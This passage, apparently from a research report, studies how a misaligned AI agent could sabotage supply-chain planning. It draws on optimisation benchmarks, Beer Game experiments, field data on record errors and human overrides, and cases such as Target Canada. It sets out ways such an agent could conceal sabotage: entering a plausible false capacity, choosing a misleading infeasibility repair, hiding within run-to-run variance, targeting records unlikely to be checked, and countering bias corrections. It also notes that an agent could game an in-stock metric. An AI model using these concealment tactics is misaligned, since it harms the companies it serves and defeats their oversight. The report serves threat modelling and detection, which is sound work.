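The other models were also small and open, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, and all are well behind frontier models. Models that had done badly on their first attempt made some of the largest gains, while the strongest gained about 6 percentage points. Luo and colleagues count a result as correct if the optimal value matches, or if the model correctly reports that no best plan exists. They acknowledge that they did not check the constraints, so a formulation without South's limit would pass.

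A model can use solver feedback to find mistakes in its formulation as well as its code, if it reads the plan and not just the error messages. In one *OptiMind* example, the code ran without errors, but the plan stored more goods than the warehouse could hold. The model noticed this and found that it had reversed an inequality. However, the feedback went to the same model that had written the formulation, which helps an honest model correct itself but doesn't give anyone else a check on a dishonest one.

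When no plan satisfies all of a model's constraints, an AI has a legitimate reason to change them. In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) used a program to insert common errors into working supply-chain models, such as a wrong lead time or a capacity below demand. Most of the errors left the solver with no feasible plan. A language model then had up to 20 steps to find out which constraints conflicted, change their limits or remove them. The 22 commercial language models tested restored a feasible plan in 27.6 per cent of cases on average, while small models trained for this task did so in 97.2 per cent.

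About one in four of the feasible repairs produced plans that conflicted with supply-chain theory, for example by making orders swing too much between stages. When only repairs that were both feasible and consistent with the theory are counted, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for the best result among commercial models at 42.2 per cent, against 81.7 per cent for the trained models. Newer models may do much better.

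In the two-route network, a repair can make the model feasible and still be wrong. If North's capacity is recorded as 39 pallets, the routes' combined capacity is one pallet below demand and the solver finds no plan. An AI agent could restore feasibility by raising North's capacity to the true 80, raising it to 40, or cutting the demand figure to 99. The second repair produces the expensive 40/60 plan, and the third leaves the region one pallet short. A person would normally look for the wrong number when a model is infeasible. If an AI agent has that job, its choice of repair becomes a control point, and the log would show a successful fix whichever repair it chose.

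### Paid projects with newer models

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on recent models. Its 31 tasks come from paid consulting projects in ten industries, worth 3.68 million dollars in total. Each agent received the client's original requirements and data, could question a simulated client, and had to deliver a working plan. Hidden programs then tested the plan against the client's rules and compared it with the solution human experts had delivered.

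| Model | Deliveries that met every rule | Quality of those deliveries (experts = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0 |

The quality scores cover different tasks for different models because each model failed on a different set. All 11 models still scored between 96.9 and 101.0, so the plans that met every rule were about as good as the experts'. The models' main weakness was that some of their plans broke a rule. Newer models have since come out, so an argument that AI can't plan well enough to matter would be based on outdated results.

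Most companies also lack hidden programs like these. Wang and colleagues could write them because the projects were finished and the clients had accepted the experts' solutions. A company that asks an agent for its first planning model has no such reference.

A constraint can also go missing because the simulated client reveals extra facts about the business only when the agent asks, and at most three per question. An agent that never asks whether South has a weekly limit may leave the limit out without entering any false numbers. A missing question is harder to notice in the transcript than a wrong answer. An honest agent can easily make the same mistake, so one such omission would be weak evidence of intent.

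### Ordering agents in the Beer Game

In the fourth role, a language model decides how much to order without a solver. Long and colleagues tested this with the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and each places one order a week with the next company up. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and shipments typically take two weeks. The players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't yet fill, and try to keep the chain's total cost low.

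Long and colleagues gave each position to a language model and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. The best arrangement used the small open model Qwen-3 4B and cut costs by up to 80 per cent compared with the student teams. Without adjustment, Qwen-3 4B cut costs by 77 per cent and GPT-5 mini by 33 per cent. The students were not professional planners, although Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which students and professionals performed similarly. All the models are less capable than the current frontier models.

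The averages hide large differences between runs. Each model played the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical customer demand and instructions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

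The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns swings in orders within one history of demand. Long and colleagues use the term agent bullwhip for differences between repeated runs that grow along the chain. If the variance is taken over runs, the effect occurs when

variance of one company's order in week t > variance of its customer's order in week t.

The differences also grew from week to week, because an unusual order changes the stock and backlog on which the agent bases later orders. They appeared even when customers ordered four units every week, so changing demand could not have caused them. Taking the most common answer from 10 or 100 samples for each decision did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy, and that repeated sampling mostly reproduced the same mistakes.

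This variation would make deliberate influence harder to detect. If a misaligned agent raised the supply chain's cost by 20 per cent, the increase would be less than half the standard deviation between honest runs for GPT-5 mini, and about one and a half standard deviations for the trained version of Qwen-3 4B. A company can't replay the same 25 weeks 30 times with its real customers. It could rerun the agent on old data, but a different order the second time wouldn't prove influence if the agent's orders often vary between runs anyway.

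Long and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was a budget that stopped agents from placing very large orders after running out of stock. It lowered average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the paper reports a saving of 3 per cent in one place and 22 per cent in another. The 22 per cent saving came with a budget of twice total customer demand, which also cut the highest cost by 45 per cent and halved the relative variation between runs. A budget restrains an agent whatever its motive, but one set at twice demand would still let an agent deliberately order a surplus.

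The second remedy was further training. Qwen-3 4B played groups of simulated games, and the training raised the probability of decisions that were followed by lower costs. One shared model learned from all four positions. As the table shows, average cost fell by 40 per cent and the variation halved. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. They did not test whether training would remove a hidden aim. An agent that pursued such an aim only outside the simulation would have received the same rewards as an honest agent.

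The failure of separate training also shows that the whole chain can be harmed without misalignment or error, since each model was learning to do what it was rewarded for. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in a Beer Game with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, where each agent's goal was to minimise its own costs. The agents were short-sighted and self-interested, and order variance grew along the chain by 74 to 82 per cent depending on the models. An investigator who found an agent shifting costs onto its suppliers would have to check its instructions before blaming the agent.

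Jiang and colleagues also compared the agents with people. The median variance of orders was only slightly lower for the DeepSeek-V3 agents than for one group of human players, 18.7 against 20.5. But the human average was more than 200 times higher, because a few people placed enormous orders. Replacing people with agents may therefore reduce the most extreme mistakes but leave much of the ordinary variation.

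An AI could influence the game without placing any orders. Long and colleagues added an orchestrator, an agent that could see the whole chain and passed selected information to the others. Sharing current customer demand reduced costs by 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 38 per cent for the older GPT-4o mini. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of its volatility brought the saving for GPT-4o mini to 69 per cent, but made the more advanced models do worse than with current demand alone. The orchestrator's choice of what to share had a large effect, even though all the information was true. A misaligned orchestrator might therefore raise costs by sending too much or too little.

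### Whether an AI would have to imitate the solver

An AI that writes the formulation can enter one false capacity, and the company's own solver will produce the 40/60 plan with a valid optimality certificate. To write the same plan directly, the AI would have to work out every quantity and satisfy every constraint, and anyone who ran a solver for comparison could discover that a better plan existed. This is trivial in a network with two routes, but it would take much more work in one with millions of variables, and the plan would lack the solver's optimality certificate.

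An AI could be expected to keep the solver because it is already installed and cheap to run, and planners are used to accepting its answers. The old limit of about 20 variables is a weaker reason, since the agents in *OR-License* produced plans as good as the experts' whenever those plans met the rules. Replacing the solver would also be a visible change to the company's software, while a wrong capacity in a formulation looks like many honest mistakes. A misaligned AI might still prefer to choose the plan directly if reviewers checked the formulation closely but accepted plans costing a few per cent more than the best one.

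In the Beer Game, the agent's order is the decision, so there is no solver to imitate. A misaligned agent would only have to keep its orders within the range an honest agent might place, which was wide for the untrained models.

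## Field data on wrong records and human overrides

In the Beer Game, honest agents' orders varied so much that a deliberate change could have passed for ordinary variation. Real companies have similar background error because people already edit stock records, forecasts, orders and delivery routes. Studies have measured how often these people are wrong, what their errors cost, and how often they change what the software proposes. None of the studies involves a misaligned AI, but they show what a company's records look like without tampering.

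### Stock records

Ordering software typically subtracts the stock on record from a target and orders the difference, so an error in that record changes the order directly. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of an American retailer and found that 65 per cent did not match the stock in the store. The average gap was five units per product, about 35 per cent of the average number on the shelf.

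Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4 per cent of the variance in the errors, and differences between stores for only 2.7 per cent. Errors tended to be larger for products that sold in large numbers, and smaller for expensive products and those the retailer counted often.

Nearly two decades later, *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same error rate for about 24,000 products in 11 stores of a British supermarket chain. Of the records, 35.3 per cent were right, 39.4 per cent showed more stock than the store had and 25.3 per cent showed less. Most errors were small, with a median of three units for overstated records and four for understated ones. Errors were larger for perishable goods and for products that staff restocked often.

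An overstated stock record can cause lasting shortages. If a shelf is empty but the record shows three units, no sale can lower the record, so the software doesn't reorder. Retail researchers call this inventory freezing. A smaller version could affect the two-route network. Suppose the region orders enough each week to bring its recorded stock up to 126 pallets, but 20 of those pallets don't exist. Until someone counts the pallets, the true stock reaches only 106 each week, and the region meets all demand in about 61 per cent of weeks instead of 90.

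To measure how such errors affect sales, Rekik and colleagues compared two similar city-centre shops. The retailer counted the stock in both, then recounted one about six months later and corrected its records. Over the next two months, sales in the recounted shop were about 11 per cent higher than expected from the comparison with the other shop. Because each group had only one shop, some other change in either shop could explain part of the difference.

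According to Rekik and colleagues, the whole gain came from products whose records had shown too much stock. This fits inventory freezing, but the evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain, because the regression compares different products after the count without adjusting for how well each sold before it. Across the 11 stores, products with overstated records tended to sell slightly more, so part of the apparent gain may reflect their popularity.

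A larger trial supports the general finding but not this detail. *Measuring the sales impact of improving inventory records* (Rekik, Syntetos and Glock, 2019) covered about a million product records in about 100 stores of seven European retailers. Correcting the records raised sales by 4 to 8 per cent, and understated records did as much harm as overstated ones. Because the trial included far more stores, its range is a safer estimate of the sales a retailer loses to accidental errors than the 11 per cent figure.

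### Planners' changes to forecasts

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and compared the software's figures and the planners' revisions with the outcomes. In three of the companies, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Increases were much less likely than decreases to improve a forecast, and were more often in the wrong direction.

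*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the same companies in more detail. Planners at a food manufacturer changed 91 per cent of the software's forecasts. Four forecasters at a national retailer changed only about 8 per cent of their more than 26,000 weekly forecasts, but that was still about 500 changes each per week.

In the three companies other than the retailer, the planners' changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Their downward changes alone would have reduced it by more than 20 points. More than a third of their upward changes were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin looked for evidence that planners had misjudged when a promotion would take effect, found none, and concluded that optimism was the most likely cause.

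The retailer's figures looked far worse, with upward changes raising the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. But its forecasters were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, much like the 90 per cent quantile in the newsvendor rule, rather than the most likely level. They still called the result a forecast, and they had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable. A manager who found one of these figures too high could not have told whether it was biased or just cautious.

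Written reasons for each change would help, but they were scarce. In a separate survey of forecasters, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record them, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) later applied one method to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward changes, especially large ones, typically helped. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. Correcting statistically for the planners' usual bias improved the forecasts.

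### Store staff and automatic orders

Store staff can override orders as well as forecasts. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines 20,787 ordering decisions about packaged meat and ready meals in three shops of an upmarket European supermarket chain. The software proposed an order in about 11,300 of these, and one designated person per product group in each shop could accept or change it. Staff reduced 15.7 per cent of the proposed orders and increased 5.6 per cent, changing about 21 per cent in total.

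Staff cut 20.7 per cent of order proposals for products that had run out in the previous week, compared with 14.6 per cent for other products. They also increased fewer of them, 3.5 per cent against 6.1 per cent. The researchers attribute the extra cuts to censorship bias, in which people mistake sales before a stockout for total demand. After allowing for other influences, they estimate that a recent stockout raised the probability of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 8.6 per cent across all decisions.

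The study estimates that when staff cut an order after a recent stockout, the product had a 37 per cent chance of running out again. For cuts without a recent stockout, the chance of running out was 15 per cent. In the study's statistical model, the earlier stockout itself accounts for about 70 per cent of this difference, because products that have just run out are more likely to run out again even if nobody cuts the order.

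The researchers then used data from two other shops to test rules that would block some of the cuts. Staff there had made 842 cuts, of which 154 were followed by a stockout.

| Cuts blocked by the rule | Number of cuts | Followed by a stockout | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the average cut | 549 | 111 | 20% |
| Larger than the average cut | 293 | 43 | 15% |
| Made after a recent stockout | 128 | 51 | 40% |

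In the simulation, the last rule increased profit by about four times as much as it increased stockholding costs. It blocked only 15 per cent of the cuts, so staff could still act on most of what they knew about local demand. The simulation leaves out some things that reduce the harm from a stockout, such as customers buying a similar product instead.

Two other studies help show when overrides are useful. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants' overrides at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar and co-authors found that supermarket managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. Such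 changes can be sensible if the software ignores the work of unpacking deliveries.

### Drivers and planned routes

Drivers make the last change to many plans. For *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery*, a student project at MIT, Li and Phillips (2018) compared 55,525 routes driven for a soft-drink company with the company's plans. Drivers changed the order of stops on 75.1 per cent of the routes.

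| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 |
| Average stops per route | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| Routes with a changed order of stops | 45.8% | 79.8% |
| Extra distance on the changed routes | 12.1% | 1.7% |

Across both countries, the new stop order added 2.6 per cent to the distance of the changed routes. Li and Phillips measured straight lines between stops to separate the effect of the order from the driver's choice of streets. They conclude that the changes had no economic value, but distance would not reflect time saved, for example, by reaching a shop before its delivery bay filled up.

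*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) reports a much larger gap for 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. The median route's predicted travel time was 54 per cent longer than the best route's. The researchers calculated the best routes themselves and did not know what guidance the couriers had received, so the figure doesn't show how often couriers overrode an instruction. Couriers tended to choose a nearby next stop even when this made the whole route slower, especially in heavy traffic or with many parcels left.

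### Whether ordinary errors would hide a deliberate one

Given these error rates, a deliberate change to a stock record would probably be hard to distinguish from an accident. If an AI overstated the stock of one in ten of a shop's 6,000 products by three units each, the shop's average error would shift by 0.3 units. In Rekik and colleagues' 11 stores, the average error already ranged from 2.8 units too high to 0.5 units too low. If the AI chose the products at random, the share of wrong records would rise by at most about 3.5 percentage points from its usual level of about 65 per cent.

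Many companies would not measure the direction of errors in their inventory records. Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025), in *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, reviewed 37 papers and found 47 uses of an error measure, only 9 of which showed whether the records were too high or too low. They also interviewed 25 retail executives and found that the most common measures in use were simple counts of right and wrong records. Such counts can't distinguish errors that roughly cancel out from errors that are all too high or all too low.

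The stock data probably already include errors caused by deliberate acts. Theft, spoilage and scanning mistakes can each leave a shelf three units short, and a later count shows only the shortage. Rekik and colleagues point out that researchers can't observe the event that caused an error.

But a count corrects a false balance whatever its cause. The 11 stores had gone 91 to 244 days since their previous count, which roughly limits how long a single false entry would last there. Frequent errors therefore help hide who made a false entry more than they help the entry last. An AI that could keep posting false stock movements could restore the error after each count, but each posting would leave a record.

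A misaligned AI's changes to forecasts could also pass as routine, particularly increases. Planners often raise forecasts by a few per cent, and in many companies nobody would expect a written reason if an AI did the same. A tracking signal might eventually reveal the bias, but a manager could reasonably attribute it to optimism. A large reduction would attract more attention, since Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have strong reasons.

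The argument is much weaker for freight rates, capacities and lead times, because none of these field studies measures how often such entries are wrong. A stock balance changes with every sale, delivery and theft, but a route's capacity may stay the same for a year, so the 65 per cent error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of master data. A false capacity for North might be the only wrong entry of its kind, in which case ordinary errors would not help to conceal it.

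### Whether staff would undo the change

Frequent overrides could also work against a misaligned AI, because a false input will move fewer goods than the mathematics predicts if staff correct or ignore the software's proposals. The supermarket data support this only in part, since staff accepted about 79 per cent of the proposed orders unchanged. Most false proposals would probably have gone through unless staff had a particular reason to doubt them.

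Staff were also much better placed to stop an order that was too large than one that was too small. They were more likely to cut a proposed order if it was large compared with the previous week's orders, which would catch some inflated forecasts. But they rarely increased an order, and did so even less often after a stockout. If an AI lowered a forecast until the shelves were empty, these staff would be more likely to deepen the shortage than to correct it. In the forecasting studies, by contrast, planners were too ready to raise their figures, so a company's planners might resist a false reduction more than its shop staff would.

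A false input is more likely to fail if it contradicts people's experience. *Algorithm Aversion*, a field study of drivers on a large ride-hailing platform, found that they were less likely to follow a recommendation if it conflicted with their own experience or with what other drivers were doing. A lorry driver sent along an unfamiliar coast road might react the same way. A small change to a familiar plan would give staff less reason to object.

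Drivers who depart from their planned routes offer little protection against changes made earlier in planning. A driver can visit stop 7 before stop 4, but can't deliver goods that were never loaded. If a false freight rate sends 40 extra pallets through South, they will still go through South even if the drivers reorder their stops. Route changes are more of an obstacle to an AI trying to get a consignment to a certain place at a certain time.

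They may also be partly predictable. Li and Phillips' models correctly predicted whether a driver would change the order of stops on 71 per cent of routes in Mexico and 84 per cent in the United States. The American result is only about four percentage points better than always predicting a change. *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen, 2025) improved on earlier methods by 19 per cent, using more than 20,000 routes from a Norwegian logistics company. An AI that planned routes could use such predictions to allow for some of the drivers' habits.

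How well staff protect against bad proposals also depends on how free they are to override them. The rule against cutting orders after a stockout makes sense if the software's proposals are sound. If an AI had inflated the forecast behind a proposal, the same rule would stop staff from correcting it. A company that prevents harmful overrides also removes some of the checks on its software. Where staff seldom override anything, as in Amazon's early trials, they provide little protection to begin with.

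None of these studies measures how far staff would correct a false input. A company could test this by planting known errors for a trial period and recording how many its staff corrected and how soon.

### Errors that someone chooses

Most of the errors in these studies were probably accidents or honest misjudgements. Someone causing errors deliberately could choose the product, the week and the direction, so the average effect of ordinary mistakes may greatly understate the possible harm. Correcting all of a shop's records raised sales by several per cent, but that figure averages over many errors that made no difference to any customer. A false record for a product about to run out would do more damage than the same error for a well-stocked one.

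*Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (Arora, Choudhary and Kireyev, 2025) examines delivery drivers who marked deliveries as failed without attempting them. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's summary, drivers did this more often when an earlier delivery to the address had failed, when the customer was unlikely to complain and when a delivery the next day was likely to succeed. In these cases, a false entry was plausible and unlikely to cause the driver trouble. A misaligned AI with access to complaint records and delivery histories could choose its false entries in the same way, and a company that checked a random sample of records would find few of them.

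Average performance is also a poor test of intent. In the car-parts experiment, merchants did well with growing products and badly with mature and declining ones. An AI that matched their gains on growing products could deliberately lose money on others and still look no worse overall than an ordinary merchant. Comparing results for each product would make such losses harder to hide, but those results would be noisier than the total.

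Corrections based on past behaviour have a similar weakness. The statistical correction that Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets tested works because planners' biases are fairly consistent. If a company knew that its planners' forecasts were usually 5 per cent too high, it could reduce all of them by about that much. An AI that knew about the correction could raise its own forecasts to compensate, and the company could not predict this from past data on human planners.

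## Case reports: failed system launches, diverted cargo and outages

In the retail field studies, correcting a shop's stock records typically raised its sales by a few per cent. Some failures have done far more damage. Bad records and forecasts have left new stores with empty shelves while their warehouses overflowed, and thieves have stolen whole truckloads by posing as the trucking company. Journalists, prosecutors and the companies themselves have described several of these cases in enough detail to show how a wrong value or instruction affected the movement of goods and how people discovered the problem.

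None of these cases involved a misaligned AI. The failed launches at Target Canada and Nike resulted mostly from errors, the cargo thefts were crimes, and the outages at Ceva and Blue Yonder followed cyberattacks. The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because a failure becomes a case report only if somebody notices it and it costs a lot. A freight bill that was 1.6 per cent too high, as in the two-route network, would not make the news. The cases can show how a wrong value spreads and what exposes it, but not how many wrong values go unnoticed.

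### Wrong item records at Target Canada

Target, an American retail chain, began opening stores in Canada in March 2013 and closed all 133 of them by April 2015. The fullest account is Canadian Grocer's *What really happened to Target Canada?* (2016), an investigation first published by Canadian Business. It draws on anonymous interviews with nearly 30 former employees. Target declined to comment on specific issues.

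Target's in-house US software would have taken too long to adapt to Canadian dollars and French characters, so the company bought a system from SAP and entered all the product records from scratch. Junior staff, many of them straight out of school, had to collect details of about 75,000 products from suppliers by a fixed deadline. A single buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 fields each, which meant 75,000 to 120,000 entries.

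Staff recorded some dimensions in inches instead of centimetres, or listed width, height and length in the wrong order. They also used wrong currencies and left out tariff codes. Target's internal investigators estimated that the information was accurate about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 98 to 99 per cent in the company's American system.

The SAP system passed these records to the programs that forecast demand, restocked the stores and ran the warehouses. According to Canadian Grocer, the restocking program used product and shelf dimensions to work out when a shelf needed more goods. If someone recorded a box 10 inches (about 25 centimetres) wide as 10 centimetres wide, the program would calculate that 13 boxes fit side by side on a 130-centimetre shelf, when only 5 do. In the first three stores, the calculations were so unreliable that Target switched the program off, and staff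 had to walk the aisles and check every shelf.

Other errors held up goods in the warehouse. An employee might order 1,000 toothbrushes and record them as ten boxes of 100, when the supplier shipped them in four boxes of 250. The total was right, but the warehouse software could not match the delivery to the record, so workers put the boxes in a "problem area". SCDigest's *Wrong Units of Measure on Cases Played Key Role in Disastrous Launch* (2014) reported that Target had more goods coming in than going out.

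Target found the cause fairly quickly. Overseas orders began to stall in 2012 because products did not fit into shipping containers as expected. That autumn, the whole merchandising division stopped its normal work for two weeks to check every entry with suppliers. The review removed the worst errors, but many others remained when the stores opened. Target did not install a check that rejected bad entries, such as a barcode with a missing digit, until 2014.

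That kind of check would do little against a misaligned AI, which could enter a plausible false number. The accuracy estimates are more useful because they cover master data, which the field studies of stock records did not. If Target's American figure refers to individual entries, a catalogue of 75,000 products with 50 fields each would still contain at least 37,500 wrong entries. A deliberate error could go unnoticed among them, though most would be in fields that don't affect where goods go.

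Comparing two companies' records can also fail to reveal some errors. According to one former employee in Canadian Grocer's account, Target used a certain date to mean the day goods would arrive at its distribution centre, while some large suppliers took it to mean the day they should send them. Both had the same date on file, but Target considered deliveries late when the suppliers thought they were on time, and nobody discovered the misunderstanding until 2014. Other former employees said its effect was limited.

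### Forecasts and a disabled alarm

Target Canada's forecasting software needed years of sales history, which new stores did not have. Buyers relied instead on projections from the American headquarters, which treated the Canadian stores as already established. Some buyers entered suppliers' guesses that Target would sell twice as much as Zellers, the chain that had occupied the buildings. One former employee said that after committing to so many stores, the company felt it had to assume sales would be good.

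The resulting orders reached the distribution centres at about the same time. By autumn 2013, three centres with about four million square feet of space were overflowing, trucks were waiting in the yards to unload, and Target was renting extra storage. Yet customers were complaining about empty shelves. Target had imported too much stock on the basis of its forecasts, and errors in its records kept much of it from reaching the stores.

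At headquarters, the software often showed products as in stock when store employees were phoning to ask where they were. Target judged its business analysts by the percentage of their products that were in stock, and a low figure could lead to a call from a vice-president. In 2014, it emerged that some analysts had switched off automatic restocking for certain products, which also stopped the software from reporting those products as out of stock. This improved the analysts' figures even though the shelves were still empty, and it partly explained the discrepancy. According to Canadian Grocer, two people involved in the discovery accepted that mistakes may also have contributed, and the software was new to the company.

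This case is the closest of these to the behaviour of a misaligned AI. The analysts had legitimate write access, and some used it to improve a percentage score in a way that harmed the company. They did not need to falsify a forecast or understand the solver. An AI agent rewarded for the same score might find the same setting, even if it had no wider aim.

Stores had been open for more than a year before anyone worked out what had happened, although the system's figures had obviously not matched the shelves for much of that time. Target then turned the function fully on, which revealed how low the true percentages were. It also built a tool that recorded when the function was on or off and whether there was a good reason, and it removed analysts' control of the function for some products.

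### Other explanations for Target's losses

Target reported losing US$941 million in its first year of trading in Canada. It blamed growing pains, the cost of expansion and price cuts to clear surplus stock. It had spent $7 billion on the project by the time it gave up, and Fortune (2015) reported that even the most optimistic forecast didn't expect the Canadian business to make a profit until 2021.

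Sources disagree about how much of this resulted from bad data. Fortune's list of causes begins with store locations. The Trade Commissioner Service's *Lessons from the greatest supply chain disaster in Canadian history* mentions high prices as well as empty shelves. Target's chief executive at the time of the launch said he would have renegotiated the property deal, under which the company had paid $1.8 billion for leases and had to open stores quickly or pay rent on empty buildings. Accenture, the consultancy that helped install the SAP system, said an independent review had found no connection between its work and the problems.

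By the end of 2014, the shelves were much better stocked, but when a new chief executive toured stores in Ontario in January 2015, he was troubled by the lack of customers. The shortages may never have been the main problem, or they may have driven customers away for good. If they did drive customers away, correcting the records came too late to undo their effect. A low forecast can become true in a similar way if customers stop visiting a shop that keeps running out.

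### Nike's duplicated orders

Nike had similar surpluses and shortages after it introduced demand-planning software from i2 Technologies in the summer of 2000. Its manufacturing cycle took nine months, and it asked retailers to order six months ahead. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, Nike had 27 order management systems around the world by 1998, and they were poorly linked to its headquarters.

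During the changeover, some orders went into both the old and new systems and others disappeared, Nike's spokesmen said in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*. If a retailer's order for 1,000 pairs is entered twice, a program that adds up orders will plan for 2,000, even though its calculations are correct. If the order is lost, the program will plan for none.

CIO reports that Nike's new system called for thousands too many Air Garnett shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans. The Los Angeles Times article *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste* put the surplus at 5 million pairs of spring shoes that Nike had no orders for, while the popular Air Force One was scarce or late. Nike had to make some of the missing shoes at the last minute and send them by air.

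Nike says it fixed the problems by autumn 2000. It did not announce the damage to its profits until early 2001, when it expected to need another six to nine months to sell the surplus. Fixing the order system could not remove the surplus, because factories had already made the shoes. A misaligned AI that caused a surplus this way would need only brief access, and the company might still be losing money from it a year later.

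Nike estimated the lost revenue at $80 million to $100 million, according to eWeek. Its profit for the quarter was $97 million, which Baseline describes as at least $48 million below forecast. Nike's chief executive complained about what he had got for $400 million, but one Wall Street analyst told CFO magazine that this was the price of a larger effort, of which the i2 project was only part.

Nike said the i2 software had not performed as expected, and i2 blamed Nike's customised installation, but both declined to tell the Los Angeles Times exactly what had gone wrong. A commentator in eWeek thought companies were buying such systems before they had sorted out their own processes. CIO magazine argued that Nike had little need for software that predicts demand from past sales, because its retailers committed to orders far in advance. Nike later stopped using the i2 demand planner for part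 of its planning.

The dispute shows how much room a failed launch leaves for competing explanations. It doesn't prove that the cause was hard to find, since each company had financial reasons to blame the other. If someone had deliberately duplicated a few orders during those months, outsiders would have had little chance of telling them apart from the accidental duplicates.

The failure is also a poor guide to what the software could do once it worked. Nike's gross margin later rose from 41.4 to 43.0 per cent over a year, and its chief financial officer attributed three-quarters of the increase to a tighter supply chain and cleaner inventories.

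### Stolen truckloads

Cargo thieves can interfere with a delivery without altering forecasts or plans. A Senate Commerce Committee document uses the term "strategic theft" for crimes in which thieves trick companies into handing over goods. It notes that thieves can do this remotely, without touching the cargo.

*United States of America v. Vagan Gulian*, a U.S. Department of Justice indictment made public in June 2026, accuses eight people of stealing at least $10 million of goods since March 2023. Typically, someone allegedly posed as a legitimate carrier to win a transport contract, and others then collected the load or diverted the truck, sometimes by altering the delivery address on the paperwork. *New York Man Charged in Multi-State Cargo-Theft Conspiracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts, describes another alleged scheme, which included a load of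 frozen snow crab.

| Load | Value | Intended route | Where it allegedly went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskey, December 2024 | $360,000 | Texas to New Jersey | Brooklyn, at least in part |
| Skin and hair products, May 2025 | $114,000 | Ohio to California | A New Jersey warehouse, then partly to Queens |
| 23,400 dozen eggs, June 2025 | $51,000 | Pennsylvania to Utah | The same warehouse |
| Clothing, July 2025 | $1,200,000 | North Carolina to Ohio | The same warehouse |
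| Liqueur, July 2025 | $300,000 | New Jersey to Virginia | The same warehouse, then Brooklyn |
| Snow crab, July 2025 | $325,000 | Massachusetts to Florida | Queens |

The charges in *Eight Charged In International Cargo Theft Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty. A separate case in Manhattan concerns six alleged thefts between October 2025 and April 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the goods were worth nearly $5 million, including more than $3.3 million of cigarettes.

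The planning software could have worked perfectly in all of these thefts. One shipper still intended its whiskey for New Jersey, and the forecast, freight rates and capacities could all have been accurate. The thefts worked through the carrier's identity and the delivery address. As with the rebooking in the two-route network, the plan no longer matched what happened.

Some thieves also change master data held outside the shipper's company. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) reports that they have altered a real carrier's contact details with the federal regulator and updated its insurance information to permit loads the carrier did not previously accept. The insurance change removes a constraint that would have blocked those bookings.

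The real carrier may not know about the theft until brokers ask about missing loads booked in its name. The intended customer also has reason to complain when the goods don't arrive. Finding out who took them takes longer. The whiskey disappeared in December 2024, and prosecutors announced the charges about 18 months later.

The FBI puts cargo theft losses in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in 2025, 60 per cent more than in 2024. The average theft was worth $273,990, which implies roughly 2,600 thefts. These figures include other kinds of cargo theft, so the losses from thefts using false identities must be smaller. Verisk (2026) estimates losses of more than $359 million in the first half of 2026, although reported incidents fell.

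### Container release codes

*Inside Job*, by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, describes how a hacker helped cocaine traffickers at European ports. A shipping company gives each container a unique code once its transport has been paid for, and a driver must present the code, along with other documents, to collect the container. In 2018, the authorities in Rotterdam noticed a sharp rise in reports of stolen and missing containers.

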